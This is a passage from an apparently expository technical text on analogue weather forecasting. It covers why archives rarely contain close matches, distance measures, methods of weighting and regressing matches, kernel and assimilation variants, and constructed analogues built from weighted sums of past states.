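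An archive must hold many states to make such a coincidence likely. Let α be the chance for one direction and M the number of independent states in the archive. Van den Dool asked for a 95% chance of at least one match. Platzer, Yiou and colleagues (2021), in *Probability Distributions for Analog-To-Target Distances*, write his condition in a form that reduces to

M > ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α^N) ≈ 3/α^N

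The table applies it to a tolerance of a tenth of a standard deviation. The last column assumes each year adds only 20 independent states, because successive days resemble each other and a search for winter matches cannot use summer maps.

| Independent directions | Chance that one past state matches | States for a 95% chance | Years of archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 18 | 52 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 in 315 | 940 | 47 |
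| 3 | 1 in 5,600 | 17,000 | 840 |
| 5 | 1 in 1.8 million | 5.3 million | 260,000 |
| 20 | 1 in 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | 10^24 |
| 25 | 1 in 2 × 10^31 | 5 × 10^31 | 3 × 10^30 |

This simplifies Van den Dool's calculation, but with about 25 directions it gives the same order of magnitude. The condition is strict, because a state that agrees in only nineteen of the twenty directions fails. If only the root-mean-square difference over all twenty directions had to stay below a tenth of a standard deviation, the chance would rise to about 3 in 10^20, still far too small for any archive.

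*A Beginners Introduction to the Analog Ensemble Technique* (Clemente-Harding, 2017) quotes both Lorenz's estimate of 140 years and Van den Dool's of 10^30 years. The estimates are compatible because they use different tolerances. Lorenz accepted half the average difference, about 55 metres at 500 hectopascals, which is more than five times the observational error that Van den Dool used. Tightening the tolerance fivefold makes a match about five times less likely in each of twenty independent directions, or 10^14 times less likely overall. Lorenz also accepted any pair of dates, which shortens the archive needed because the number of pairs grows with the square of its length.

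A forecaster with a real archive has to accept a looser match. Fifty years of maps, which amount to 1,000 independent states on the assumption above, will probably contain a match in all twenty directions only if the two states may differ by up to 1.6 standard deviations in each. The maps in such a match are about 0.6 times as far apart as unrelated maps, which is not much worse than the closest pairs Lorenz found.

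The best large-area match known when Van den Dool wrote his book was hardly better. In late July 1999, the 500 hectopascal flow outside the tropics in the Southern Hemisphere resembled that of a day in May 1977. Nearly every area of unusually high or low heights on one map had a counterpart on the other. But the maps differed by 71.6 metres, over seven times the observational error, and the correlation between their departures from normal was only 0.81.

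### How long a system takes to return

In 1890 the mathematician Henri Poincaré proved that certain systems almost always return, again and again, as close as we like to a state they have already passed through. His theorem covers frictionless systems that stay within a limited range of states. Cecconi and colleagues point out that it extends to systems with friction, such as the atmosphere, once they have settled into the set of states they keep visiting in the long run, which mathematicians call the *attractor*.

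An endless archive would therefore contain a match as close as desired. The theorem does not give the waiting time, but *Kac's lemma*, published by Mark Kac in 1947, states that the average time between visits to a region of states is one divided by the probability of finding the system there.

If the system visits the region n times in T steps, the average interval between visits is T/n. Over a long enough record, the fraction of time that the system spends in the region, n/T, approaches the region's probability, p, so the average interval approaches 1/p. The only assumption is ergodicity, which means that over a single long record, the system visits every region in proportion to its probability.

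In the example with two directions, p is 1 in 315, so a match turns up on average once in 315 independent states. Because matches arrive irregularly, an archive of 315 states has only a 63% chance of containing one, and a 95% chance requires an archive three times as long.

Ernst Zermelo objected to Ludwig Boltzmann's theory of heat, arguing that if every state recurs, nothing in nature can be truly irreversible. Boltzmann replied that a body's initial state would return, but only after so long that nobody could ever observe it. Cecconi and colleagues note that these long waiting times, which answer Zermelo's objection to statistical mechanics, also rule out the analogue method for systems with many independent parts.

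### Dimension and chaos

For a very close match, the probability of the region depends on the *attractor dimension*, D, which measures how quickly states become scarce as the search radius shrinks. If the system ranges over a distance R and the forecaster wants a match within ε, the archive needs about

M ~ (R/ε)^D

states. On a line, D is 1 and halving the tolerance doubles the archive. On a flat surface, D is 2 and the archive grows fourfold. D plays the same role here as the effective degrees of freedom do in Van den Dool's calculation, although researchers measure the two differently.

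Cecconi and colleagues tested the relation on a simple model that Lorenz introduced in 1996. Its variables X(1) to X(N) stand for an atmospheric quantity at N points around a circle of latitude, and each one changes according to

dX(n)/dt = X(n−1)·[X(n+1) − X(n−2)] − X(n) + F

The product represents transport by the wind, the −X(n) term represents friction, and F is a constant push that keeps the system moving. They set F to 5 and ran the model with 20 variables and with 21. Both versions are chaotic. For each version, they chose 1,000 reference states and searched for matches in archives of a thousand to ten million states.

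In the model with 21 variables, the search found matches as close as a ten-thousandth of the attractor's size. With 20 variables, it found none much closer than a hundredth, even among ten million states. The attractor dimension was 3.1 with 21 variables and 6.6 with 20. The dimension normally rises with the number of variables, but Cecconi and colleagues chose settings where it fell, to show that the number of variables is a poor guide to the archive length needed.

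Both versions were chaotic, so the experiment alone cannot show that chaos is irrelevant to the search. We can see that it is irrelevant from a set of n oscillators whose frequencies have no common multiple. This system is not chaotic, yet the time it takes to return close to its starting point also grows exponentially with n.

Once the forecaster has found a match, chaos makes its initial error grow. Extending the useful forecast by one error-doubling time requires a match twice as close, and so an archive 2^D times as long, where D is the dimension. The archive must be about nine times as long for a dimension of 3.1, almost a hundred times for 6.6, and about a million times for 20.

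The same scarcity affects attempts to measure the dimension from data. One recommendation is to use at least 42^D states for a dimension of D, or about 130 million for a dimension of 5 and over five billion for 6. In the 1980s many researchers overlooked this requirement, and a number of misleading papers on chaos in experimental data appeared, some in important journals.

### Slow variables and the tides

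The atmosphere has large, slow features and small, fast ones, and a forecaster may care only about the large ones. To test whether poor matches are good enough to forecast them, Cecconi and colleagues used a second model by Lorenz, in which each of 5 slow variables is coupled to 10 fast ones. The fast variables change ten times as quickly and are 20, 50 or 100 times smaller.

At very small distances the whole system had a dimension of about 10. At larger distances, where the small variables hardly affect the total, the dimension fell to about 3. A mediocre match for the whole system can therefore be fairly common and still be good for the slow part. Errors in the slow part should also grow more slowly, at roughly a tenth of the fastest rate. This is more encouraging than the 10^30-year figure, but it helps only if the slow part has few independent directions, and large-scale weather maps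 have dozens.

Tides have few degrees of freedom. Laplace worked out the equations for them, but the shape of the coast and the sea floor makes them impractical to solve directly for a given harbour. Since the first half of the nineteenth century, people have instead compiled tide tables from past records. Lord Kelvin and George Darwin showed that a sum of some 10 to 20 regular cycles reproduces the water level well. The frequencies of the cycles come from astronomy and their strengths from the local record. They built a machine of gears and pulleys to add up the cycles, and such machines remained in use until digital computers replaced them in the twentieth century.

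More recent analyses of water-level records found effective dimensions between 3 and 4. Small eddies must give the sea as a whole a far higher dimension, but they have little effect on its level. The records also gave an error growth rate of about 5 per day, so small errors double in a little over three hours. Analogues could therefore be found and used for forecasts a few hours ahead. The tide tables are not analogue forecasts, because they add up known cycles instead of searching for similar days. They show that past records can be enough when few independent quantities are at work, but they also benefit from the regular pull of the Moon and Sun, which the weather lacks.

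### Some states wait longer than others

Kac's lemma gives an average wait, and the actual wait for a particular state can be very different. Nicolis (1998), as summarised by Platzer and colleagues, found that the spread of waiting times can be very large compared with their mean. Waits also differ strongly across the attractor, so some states need a much longer archive than others. An archive that usually supplies good matches may still have none for an unusual day, and unusual days often matter most to forecasters.

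A forecaster usually cannot choose the length of the archive, so Platzer and colleagues asked instead how far away the closest matches will be in the archive that exists. Because most applications use several matches, typically a few tens, Platzer and colleagues also calculated the distance to the k-th closest match, not just the first.

Their reasoning starts from the number of archive states within a distance r of today's. This number is random, with an average of M·r^d, where d is the dimension near today's state and r is in suitable units. The k-th match lies at distance r if k − 1 states are closer and one is exactly there, which gives the probability density

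p(r) = d·M·r^(d−1) · (M·r^d)^(k−1)/(k−1)! · e^(−M·r^d)

From this they obtained two simple approximations. The average distance to the k-th match is about (k/M)^(1/d), and its relative spread is about 1/(d√k).

In a system with two dimensions, the thirtieth match is about five times as far as the first, so using thirty matches includes some poor ones. With sixteen dimensions it is only about 24% farther, so the first match is hardly better than the thirtieth. By the same formula, a tenfold increase in the archive length M reduces the distance to the matches by a factor of 3.2 in two dimensions but by only 13% in sixteen.

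A test of the theory on real weather used five years of hourly winds over the sea around Brittany, at 8,190 grid points of a regional reanalysis. The dimension varied from hour to hour, mostly between 7 and 19, with an average of 16. Successive hours are so alike that the roughly 40,000 hourly maps amounted to only 1,500 to 3,000 independent states. Even so, the average distances to the eight closest matches agreed well with the theory, although the distances varied less than it predicts.

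When the dimension is very high, the nearest state in the archive can be almost as far away as the farthest, which makes the search meaningless. In the Brittany data, the distance to the nearest state was rarely more than 0.3 times the distance to the farthest, so distance still distinguished good matches from bad ones.

They also ran forecasts with Lorenz's 1996 model, using 12 variables in one experiment and 20 in another. The dimensions were about 8 and 12. To keep matches equally dense, they had to make the second archive a hundred times as long as the first. The forecast errors were then of similar size in the two experiments.

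### Smaller areas and fewer patterns

Since no archive can grow fast enough, the practical remedy is to reduce the number of directions that must match. Van den Dool concluded that archives of 10 to 100 years offer a realistic chance of a good match only over a small area, or in two or three leading patterns. These patterns usually come from a statistical analysis that finds the map shape accounting for the most variation in the data, then the shape accounting for the most of what remains, and so on. A forecaster who keeps only the first few can describe each day by a few numbers. Forecasters can also combine several past maps into one that fits today's, as Van den Dool proposed in the same paper, or search simulated years as well as observed ones. Ding (2018) notes that analogues may also be more useful for problems that have few effective degrees of freedom.

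How far to cut depends on how many matches the forecast requires. Platzer and colleagues showed that if a single match is close enough in d₁ dimensions, then K matches are close enough only in

d₁ × (1 − ln K / ln M)

dimensions. With an archive of 10,000 independent states, a forecaster who could afford ten dimensions for one match can afford only about six for 25 matches. The formula does not show how much useful information the discarded dimensions contained. Two or three patterns may describe the broad flow well and still miss the storm that decides tomorrow's weather.

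In 1989, forecasters had practically given up on analogues for short-range forecasts because a 30-year archive held no good matches for a whole hemisphere. Van den Dool tried matching smaller areas. To forecast the 500 hectopascal height at one point 12 hours ahead, he required the past map to match only within about 900 kilometres of that point. The forecast for a neighbouring point could use a different past date.

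He made 3,000 such forecasts for winter days at a point over West Virginia. An analogue had to lie within about 40 metres of the current map to beat persistence, and a 15-year archive almost always contained one that close. The average starting difference was 33 metres, less than half the difference between the 1999 and 1977 maps, and a few per cent of the matches were within observational error.

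When he averaged the five closest matches, the forecasts had a root-mean-square error of 52 metres and a correlation of 0.95 with the observed departures from normal. That correlation overstates the method's skill, because the height 12 hours later is usually close to its present value. The correlation between the forecast and observed changes in height, a fairer test, was 0.77. Beating persistence was still an achievement at the time, because persistence was usually more accurate at short range than most other early attempts to forecast directly from the current weather.

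The small circle limits the lead time, because weather from outside it soon arrives. A disturbance that moves at 50 kilometres an hour crosses 900 kilometres in 18 hours. Van den Dool therefore worked in 12-hour steps. He first forecast the height at each of 25 points on a grid about 2,000 kilometres across to make a map for 12 hours ahead. The forecasts for different points drew on different past dates, but the map looked like real weather. Over many cases, such maps predicted the height differences between points, and so the winds, with some skill. He then searched the archive for matches to the forecast map and used what followed them to forecast 24 hours ahead. The margin over persistence was larger at 24 hours than at 12.

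There were usually several good matches, and the spread of their successors turned out to be an excellent guide to the forecast's skill.

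## How are matches chosen and turned into a forecast?

Every analogue forecaster has to decide what to compare, over what area, how to measure the difference and how many matches to use. Different choices can produce very different forecasts from the same archive. Physical reasoning narrows the options, and forecasters usually settle the rest by testing settings on past dates and keeping those that forecast best.

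### Variables, region and season

The Dutch weather service, KNMI (2009), defines an analogue by the fields compared, the area they cover and the measure of distance. A match must resemble the present state in whatever affects the forecast, but each additional quantity makes good matches rarer. Fraedrich (2007), in *Forecasting*, describes a scheme for forecasting tropical cyclone tracks that worked best with 12 numbers. These were the storm's north–south movement, east–west movement and cosine of latitude, each taken at four points in time, six hours apart. Adding more variables increased the errors.

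A larger region has the same drawback. Lguensat, Tandeo and colleagues tested this in *The Analog Data Assimilation*, using Lorenz's 1996 model, which has 40 variables around a circle of latitude. In one version, they looked for past states that resembled the current one in all 40 variables. In the other, they forecast each variable separately, matching only that variable and its two nearest neighbours on each side. With their most accurate forecasting formula, the five-variable matches did better for roughly the first two and a half days, presumably until influences from farther around the circle arrived.

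The time of year affects almost every weather variable, so forecasters usually subtract the normal value for the date and compare the departures, or *anomalies*. But the same anomaly can develop differently in January and in July because the winter jet stream is stronger. Forecasters therefore also search only similar dates. Platzer and Chapron (2025), in *The Effects of Unresolved Scales on Analogue Forecasting Ensembles*, give two months either side of the date as typical. That window excludes two thirds of the archive, so 180 years of records supply as many candidates as 60 years would without it.

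The forecaster can then replace each map with its leading patterns. If P₁, P₂ and so on are the patterns, the anomaly at point i is approximately

x′(i) ≈ c₁P₁(i) + c₂P₂(i) + … + cₘPₘ(i)

and the coefficients c₁ to cₘ describe the whole map. The patterns are at right angles to each other, in the mathematical sense. If they all have unit length, the squared differences between two sets of coefficients add up to the squared differences between the two simplified maps. A search can then compare ten coefficients instead of a thousand heights and give nearly the same ranking, provided that the ten patterns account for most of the variation.

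### Four measures of distance

Let x(i) be today's value at point i, a(i) the value on a past map, and n the number of points. The *root-mean-square distance* is

d = √[ (1/n) Σ (x(i) − a(i))² ]

The distance is in the same units as the field, so forecasters can compare it directly with the observational error. On a regular grid of latitude and longitude, they usually give points near the poles less weight because the points are closer together there. The distance does not depend on how the differences are arranged. An error of 30 metres spread smoothly over a continent counts the same as errors of 30 metres that alternate in sign from point to point, although the map with alternating errors would have very different winds.

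The *anomaly correlation* compares the shapes of two anomaly maps:

r = Σ x′(i)·a′(i) / √[ Σ x′(i)² · Σ a′(i)² ]

The correlation r between two anomaly maps is 1 if they have the same shape, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Multiplying every anomaly on one map by ten leaves r unchanged, so it doesn't measure strength. Some forecasters first subtract each map's own average, which also removes the effect of its overall level.

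Teweles and Wobus proposed their score in 1954 for grading forecast maps. It compares gradients, which are the differences Δx and Δa between neighbouring points:

S1 = 100 × Σ |Δx − Δa| / Σ max(|Δx|, |Δa|)

The sums run over all neighbouring pairs, north–south and east–west. The score ranges from 0, when all the gradients agree, to 200. Because the large-scale wind follows the gradient of the height field, a low score means similar winds. The score therefore suits rain forecasts, since the winds carry the moisture. Adding 100 metres to every height on a map does not change the score, even though greater heights usually mean warmer air.

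The three measures can disagree completely. Suppose today's anomalies at four points in a row are 60, 20, −20 and −60 metres, and the normal map is flat.

| Past map | Anomalies (metres) | Root-mean-square distance | Anomaly correlation | Teweles–Wobus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's map raised by 50 metres | 110, 70, 30, −10 | 50 | 0.67 | **0** |
| Today's map at half strength | 30, 10, −10, −30 | 22 | **1.00** | 50 |
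| Today's map with a kink in the middle | 60, −10, 10, −60 | **21** | 0.88 | 67 |

Each measure picks a different map (in bold), and the kinked map, which has the smallest distance, has the worst gradients.

The *Mahalanobis distance* takes into account how the values normally vary together:

D = √[ (x − a)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − a) ]

Here x and a are the two states written as columns of numbers, and C is the covariance matrix, which contains the variance of each quantity and the covariance of each pair. For example, the heights at two neighbouring points, measured in standard deviations, might have a correlation of 0.9. A past map that is half a standard deviation higher than the current one at both points has an ordinary distance of 0.71, and so does a map that is half a standard deviation higher at one point and lower by the same amount at the other. The Mahalanobis distance is 0.51 for the first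 map and 2.24 for the second, because the two heights rarely move in opposite directions.

The Mahalanobis distance can mislead because it gives every independent pattern equal weight, even those that account for little of the variation in the weather. A faint pattern made up mostly of observational error then counts as much as the position of the jet stream. Forecasters can avoid this by discarding the minor patterns before calculating the distance.

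Some forecasters use two measures together. For every day since 1948, LSCE's *Continuous time analogues*, a data file from a French climate laboratory, lists the 20 past sea-level pressure maps with the smallest root-mean-square distance from that day's map, and the correlation for each. LSCE counts a match as good only if its correlation is above 0.65 and its distance is in the lowest 30%. The correlation guards against pairs of nearly normal maps, which always have a small distance between them but may have nothing else in common.

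### Matching histories instead of single moments

Often the archive contains only part of the state, such as the water level at one harbour or the pressure at one station. A single reading is then a poor basis for a match. A photograph of a child on a swing shows where the swing is but not which way it is moving, and predicting its motion requires both. A second photograph taken shortly before would show the direction, and earlier readings can help in the same way.

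*Time-delay embedding* applies the same idea to a series of readings s(t). The forecaster describes the present by a list of recent values,

x(t) = ( s(t), s(t−τ), s(t−2τ), …, s(t−(M−1)τ) )

where τ is the delay and M the number of values, and then searches the archive for similar lists. A theorem that Floris Takens published in 1981 gives the conditions under which this works. Fraedrich and Rückert (1998), in *Metric adaption for analog forecasting*, state that if the attractor has dimension D, then 2D + 1 values are generally enough for each list to correspond to exactly one state of the full system. For the harbour tides, with a dimension between 3 and 4, nine values would be enough.

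Zhao and Giannakis (2014), in *Analog Forecasting with Dynamics-Adapted Kernels*, tested analogue forecasts on a six-variable model of the jet stream crossing mountains, using an archive of 10,000 simulated days. Matching only two of the variables gave much worse forecasts than matching all six. Matching 22 successive daily values of the same two variables recovered nearly all of the lost skill.

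If the delay τ is very short, successive values are almost identical and add little information. Fraedrich and Rückert found that closely correlated values made forecasts worse, and Fraedrich suggests a delay near the time at which the series is no longer correlated with its earlier values. The theorem also does not provide the matches. From 14 winters of daily pressure at one place, Fraedrich estimated a dimension of about 7, but he warned that this described the weather at a single station, not the whole atmosphere. Measurement errors also make every real reconstruction imperfect.

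In a record with frequent readings, the states most similar to the one at 3 p.m. last Tuesday are probably those at 2 p.m. and 4 p.m. on the same day. In a test on past dates, using the 4 p.m. state as a match would reveal much of the weather being forecast. Ten matches from one afternoon are also hardly better than one, because they all lead into the same weather. Fraedrich and Rückert therefore require matches to be separated from the present state, and from each other, by at least about the time over which the series stays correlated. Paparella, Provenzale and colleagues (1997), in *Local random analogue prediction of nonlinear processes*, suggest the milder remedy of giving less weight to matches that are close together in time.

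### Learning the measure from past errors

A forecaster need not give every quantity the same importance. In *metric adaptation*, Fraedrich and Rückert put an adjustable weight G(i) on each component of the distance,

d² = Σ G(i)·(x(i) − a(i))²

and let past forecasts determine the weights. All the weights start at 1. For each state in the first half of the record, the program finds the two nearest matches and checks which one gave the better forecast. For each component, it then divides the average squared difference of the nearest matches by that of the better matches, and multiplies G(i) by the result. If the squared difference in some component averages 0.04 for the nearest matches and 0.02 for the better ones, the weight doubles. The program repeats the procedure until the error falls by less than 3% over ten rounds.

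They tried the method on four simple chaotic systems with 10,000 values each and tested it on the half of each record that the program had not used. The baseline was the best unweighted search that used all the components or any subset of them. Adaptation reduced the error most, by 64%, for the Hénon map, a pair of equations used to study chaos. The error in that test was the share of forecasts that strayed by more than a tenth of a standard deviation within five steps. The error fell by 29% for Lorenz's three-variable model of convection, by 11% for a model of light in an optical cavity, and by 8% for a model of white blood cell counts.

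The rule can overshoot, because a few cases may change a weight in a way that harms the rest. In the optical test, the program reached a good solution and then moved past it. Fraedrich and Rückert recommend setting some states aside and stopping when the error on them rises. Bliefernicht and Bárdossy (2009), in *Metric optimisation for analogue forecasting by simulated annealing*, used a random search instead, for forecasts of hydrological variables. Simulated annealing sometimes accepts a worse setting early on, which helps it escape solutions that are better only than nearby ones. Both methods need many independent cases. Five thousand states are plenty for tuning eight weights, but a weather archive may contain only a few hundred independent winter days.

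### How many matches, and how much weight?

A forecast from one match includes every peculiarity of that occasion. Averaging k independent matches reduces these chance effects by a factor of about √k, but the matches become poorer as k grows, and the average drifts towards climatology. This is the trade-off between variance and bias. A longer archive allows more matches of the same quality. Paparella and colleagues note that k should grow without limit as the archive grows, but as an ever smaller share of it.

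In practice, the number of matches varies widely. Paparella and colleagues got similar results with any number from 2 to 10 when they weighted the matches by distance. Lguensat and colleagues used 50. They also considered accepting every state within a fixed distance, which would give common situations many matches and rare ones few.

Weighting the matches makes the choice of k less critical, because poor matches have less influence on the forecast. The table shows five schemes applied to the toy archive. In that archive, A lies 0.22 from the present state and was followed by 0.4, while C lies 0.67 away and was followed by 1.3.

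| Scheme | Weight on A | Weight on C | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest match only | 1 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Inverse distance, 1/d | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Gaussian, e^(−λd²) | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.66 |
| 1 − d²/d²(next) | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| Equal weights | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

For the Gaussian weights, Lguensat and colleagues set λ to one divided by the median distance of the matches, so the weights adapt to how crowded the archive is near the present state. Fraedrich uses the scheme in the fourth row, where d(next) is the distance to the first state left out, here B at 1.52. A match's weight falls smoothly to zero as its distance approaches d(next), so the forecast doesn't jump when one state replaces another among the matches.

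Averaging helps keep errors small, but the average settles towards a constant as the lead time grows, which real weather doesn't do. Paparella and colleagues wanted realistic sequences that could fill gaps in a record or supply artificial weather to another model. At each step, they drew one match at random, with probability proportional to 1/d, and applied the change that had followed it. From 4,096 values of a random process, they produced new series with a similar distribution and a similar mix of fast and slow variation. The method could not produce extremes far beyond those in the record.

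The spread of the successors also depends on small-scale motions missing from the archive. Platzer and Chapron represented these motions by adding random noise to Lorenz's three-variable model. They compared the successors of 50 matches with 50 runs that began at the true state but received different noise. The successors were too widely spread at first, because the matches started some distance from the true state. Their spread then grew much as it did in the runs, so it was a fair guide to the uncertainty from the missing motions except at very short lead times.

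### Average, add the change, or fit a line

So far the forecast has been a weighted average of the successors, which researchers call the *locally constant* method. Write a(k) for the matches, s(k) for their successors, w(k) for weights that add up to 1, and x for the present state. The forecast is

Σ w(k)·s(k)

The *locally incremental* method adds the average change to the present state:

x + Σ w(k)·(s(k) − a(k))

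In the toy archive, the first number fell from 0.9 to 0.4 after A and from 1.6 to 1.3 after C. With equal weights, the average change is −0.4, which gives a forecast of 0.60. This matches the outcome assumed earlier, but a match in a made-up example doesn't show that the method is better.

The *locally linear* method fits a regression from the matches to their successors and applies it to the present state:

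Σ w(k)·s(k) + S·(x − m)

where m is the weighted average of the matches and S is the fitted slope, a matrix when the state has several components. The average of A and C is 1.25 in the first number, 0.25 above the present value, and the average of their successors is 0.85. A line through the two cases, using the first number only, has a slope of 1.29, which gives a forecast of 0.85 − 1.29 × 0.25 = 0.53.

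Platzer, Yiou and colleagues (2020), in *Using local dynamics to explain analog forecasting of chaotic systems*, point out that the other two methods are special cases of this formula. A slope of 0 gives the plain average, and a slope of 1 gives the added change. The methods differ in how much they assume a small difference in the present state matters later.

The true size of that effect is the *Jacobian*, J, a matrix that shows how the system stretches, shrinks and turns small differences over the lead time. If the matches are close and the archive follows the same laws as the real system, the errors are approximately

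| Method | Main error |
|---|---|
| Locally constant | J·(m − x) |
| Locally incremental | (J − 1)·(m − x) |
| Locally linear | Proportional to the square of the distances |

For a state with several components, 1 stands for the identity matrix. At very short leads, differences have had almost no time to change, so J is close to 1. The incremental error is then almost zero, while the plain average keeps the whole initial mismatch. If J is 1.1 in the toy archive, the error is 0.28 for the plain average and only 0.03 for the added change. If differences shrink to a fifth over the lead time, so that J is 0.2, the errors are 0.05 for the plain average and −0.20 for the added change, so the plain average is more accurate. With one variable, adding the change is better whenever J exceeds 0.5.

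Regression estimates J from the matches themselves, so it is usually the most accurate of the three. Lguensat and colleagues found it the most accurate in forecasts of the 40-variable model. It also requires the most data, because there must be at least as many matches as components. In one example from Platzer and colleagues, which used an eight-variable version of the same model and only nine matches, the typical error in the estimated entries of J was 2.66, although the true entries were about 1 or smaller. Describing the matches by only the leading patterns that accounted for 95% of their variance cut the error to 0.19. Forecasting each variable from itself and its four nearest neighbours cut it to 0.10.

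More matches do not always help. The states of Lorenz's three-variable model lie almost on a flat sheet, so even 40 matches give little information about differences at right angles to it. A regression therefore cannot recover the full Jacobian, but it can still forecast well because the present state lies on the sheet too.

None of the three methods can correct for an archive that follows different laws from the system being forecast, such as one from a faulty climate model, because the resulting error is the same in all three formulas. The analysis also holds only until small differences grow large.

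### Kernel analogue forecasting

A forecast from a single match has another weakness, which is that it can change abruptly. As the present state moves gradually, the nearest past state stays the same for a while and then switches to another, which may have a very different successor. Zhao and Giannakis avoid the jumps by using a smooth *kernel*, a function that measures similarity. In the simplest version, the weight on each archived state is

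w(i) = e^(−d(i)²/ε) / Σ e^(−d(j)²/ε)

where the sum runs over the whole archive. A very small ε brings back the single nearest match, and a very large one gives the average of the whole record.

This smoothing blurs the forecast even if the archive contains the present state exactly, because that state's neighbours still receive weight. To reduce the blurring, Zhao and Giannakis make a first forecast with a wide kernel, work out the errors it would have made on the archive's own dates, and forecast those errors with a narrower kernel. They add this correction and repeat the process until the errors on the archive dates start to rise. Their preferred kernel also uses the direction in which the system is moving, and gives more weight to past states that lie ahead of or behind the present one along that path.

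They tested the method on North Pacific sea surface temperatures from a climate simulation, using 400 years as the archive and the next 400 as the test. Each state was a two-year history at 6,671 grid points, or 160,104 numbers. One target was the *Pacific decadal oscillation*, a slow shift in temperature between the waters east of Japan and those along the North American coast. The kernel forecasts kept a correlation above 0.5 with the simulated outcome for 32 months, compared with 25 months for persistence. Forecasts from a single match did not beat persistence at any lead time.

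The 32-month limit is optimistic for the real ocean. The archive and test data came from the same simulation, and Zhao and Giannakis used the kernel itself to construct the index they were forecasting, partly because an index built this way would vary slowly. When the archive came from a simulation with a coarser atmosphere than the test simulation, the limit fell to 30 months, six months longer than for persistence.

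### Analogue data assimilation

Every method described here assumes that the forecaster knows the present state. Observations are incomplete and contain errors, so forecasting centres estimate the state by *data assimilation*, which corrects a short forecast with new observations, weighting the forecast and the observations according to their uncertainty. If the forecast has an error variance of 1 and an observation of the same quantity has an error variance of 2, the estimate moves a third of the way from the forecast to the observation.

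Lguensat and colleagues used an analogue search in place of the physical model that normally produces the short forecast between observations. They began with an ensemble of 1,000 estimates of the state, moved each one forward using 50 matches, and corrected them when observations arrived. They used the spread of the ensemble to estimate the forecast's uncertainty. A second pass, called smoothing, worked backwards through the record so that later observations could improve earlier estimates.

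They tested this on the 40-variable model with an archive equivalent to 13 years. The observations covered only 20 of the variables, with a typical error of 1.41. The table gives the typical error of the estimates over all 40 variables.

| | Average of successors | Added change | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past and present observations only | 1.83 | 1.79 | 1.40 |
| With smoothing | 1.32 | 1.29 | 0.97 |

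With regression and smoothing, the estimates were more accurate than the observations, even though half of the variables had no observations. The method also tolerated an imperfect archive. In a test on Lorenz's three-variable model, the error was 1.21 with an archive from the correct equations and 1.29 when Lguensat and colleagues mixed in two archives generated with a wrong parameter. With only the two wrong archives, it rose to 1.42.

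Lguensat and colleagues consider a direct search unrealistic for systems with more than about ten dimensions, so using the method for the real atmosphere or ocean would require splitting the state into small regions and separate scales. *Analog ensemble data assimilation and a method for constructing analogs with variational autoencoders* (2020) describes a more cautious use of analogues. A physical model still makes the forecast, and analogues generated by a neural network supply only the ensemble that represents the forecast's uncertainty.

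## Can a match be built by combining past states?

Weighting the nearest matches still leaves a forecaster dependent on what the archive holds. In a 1994 paper, Van den Dool estimated that a close hemispheric match would take about 10^30 years to appear, and proposed building one from a weighted sum of past states instead. The weights are chosen so that the sum reproduces today's state. Van den Dool called this sum a *constructed analogue*. To make the forecast, the forecaster applies the same weights to the states that followed each past state.

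A constructed analogue can include past states that look little like the present and subtract some of them, unlike a weighted average of close matches.

### Finding the weights

The values have to be anomalies, so that a negative weight turns a warm month into an equally cold one. Suppose that the numbers in the toy archive are anomalies. The present state is (1.0, 0.5), A is (0.9, 0.7) and C is (1.6, 0.2). The weights a and c must satisfy

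0.9a + 1.6c = 1.0
0.7a + 0.2c = 0.5

The solution is a = 0.638 and c = 0.266, and the weighted sum of A and C matches the current state exactly, though neither does alone. The first number was 0.4 a day after A and 1.3 a day after C, so its forecast is 0.638 × 0.4 + 0.266 × 1.3 = 0.60.

Real maps contain many more numbers, and forecasters find the weights by least squares. Let x be the present state, X a matrix with one past state in each column, and α the list of weights. The weights that bring the sum Xα closest to x are

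α = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀx

The entries of XᵀX measure how similar each pair of past states is, and the entries of Xᵀx measure how similar each past state is to the present one. If two past years are nearly identical, the formula can give most of the weight to one and little to the other.

A perfect fit does not guarantee a good forecast. B and D also reproduce the present state exactly, but with weights of −9 and −13. The two states are nearly opposite, so their weighted sum is a small difference between large quantities. The forecast is 0.30, but it would have been −0.60 if B's successor had been −0.8 instead of −0.9. When the successors have independent errors of equal variance, the forecast's error variance is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. That sum is 0.48 for A and C and 250 for B and D.

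With all four states and only two numbers to match, infinitely many sets of weights fit, and XᵀX has no inverse. Forecasters solve both problems by adding a small positive number λ, called a *ridge*, to each diagonal entry:

α = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀx

where I is the identity matrix. The ridge gives up a little accuracy in the fit in return for smaller weights. With λ = 0.1, the weights on A, B, C and D are 0.35, 0.08, 0.44 and −0.08. The sum is (0.97, 0.48) instead of (1.0, 0.5), and the forecast is again 0.60.

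Forecasters also reduce each map to its leading patterns. If there are nearly as many patterns as past years, there is little choice in the weights, and they may have to be large to fit every pattern. Van den Dool, Huang and Fan (2003), in *Performance and analysis of the constructed analogue method*, recommend keeping at most about half as many patterns as years. They kept 30 patterns for 66 years of soil moisture maps of the United States. The 30 patterns accounted for at least 90% of the variation in those maps but only about 85% in a new map, and features as large as half a state could disappear.

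### Surface weather, sea temperature and soil moisture

In a 1994 test, Van den Dool estimated the surface weather over the United States from the simultaneous height of the 700 hectopascal surface, about three kilometres up. Constructed analogues did this conclusively better than natural ones. The test showed that a sum of past maps fitted to one variable can also estimate another, but not that it can forecast either one at a later date.

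The US Climate Prediction Center, part of the national weather service, applied the method to sea surface temperature in the tropical Pacific. According to IRI's *CPC Constructed Analogue (CA) Statistical Model*, a summary by a climate institute at Columbia University, the model matched the first five patterns of global sea temperature in four successive three-month periods, so each state was only 20 numbers long. The forecasters judged its skill competitive with the other statistical and physical models of the mid-1990s. From data up to November 1996, it predicted moderate warming by the end of 1997, but the warming became one of the strongest El Niños of the century.

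For soil moisture, van den Dool and colleagues had no long observed record, so they calculated monthly values from rain and temperature since 1931. To reproduce the map for the end of April 2000, they needed a weighted sum of all 66 years, with no weight larger than 0.2 in absolute value. After they reduced the map to 30 patterns, the sum matched it to within a few millimetres, compared with a typical anomaly of about 50 mm. They then made forecasts for 1981 to 2001, each time leaving out the year they were predicting.

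| Forecast, skipping one month | Correlation with outcome |
|---|---|
| Monthly soil moisture | About 0.6 (nearly 0.7 in spring, under 0.5 in autumn) |
| Monthly evaporation | 0.65 in July and August, just under 0.3 in winter |
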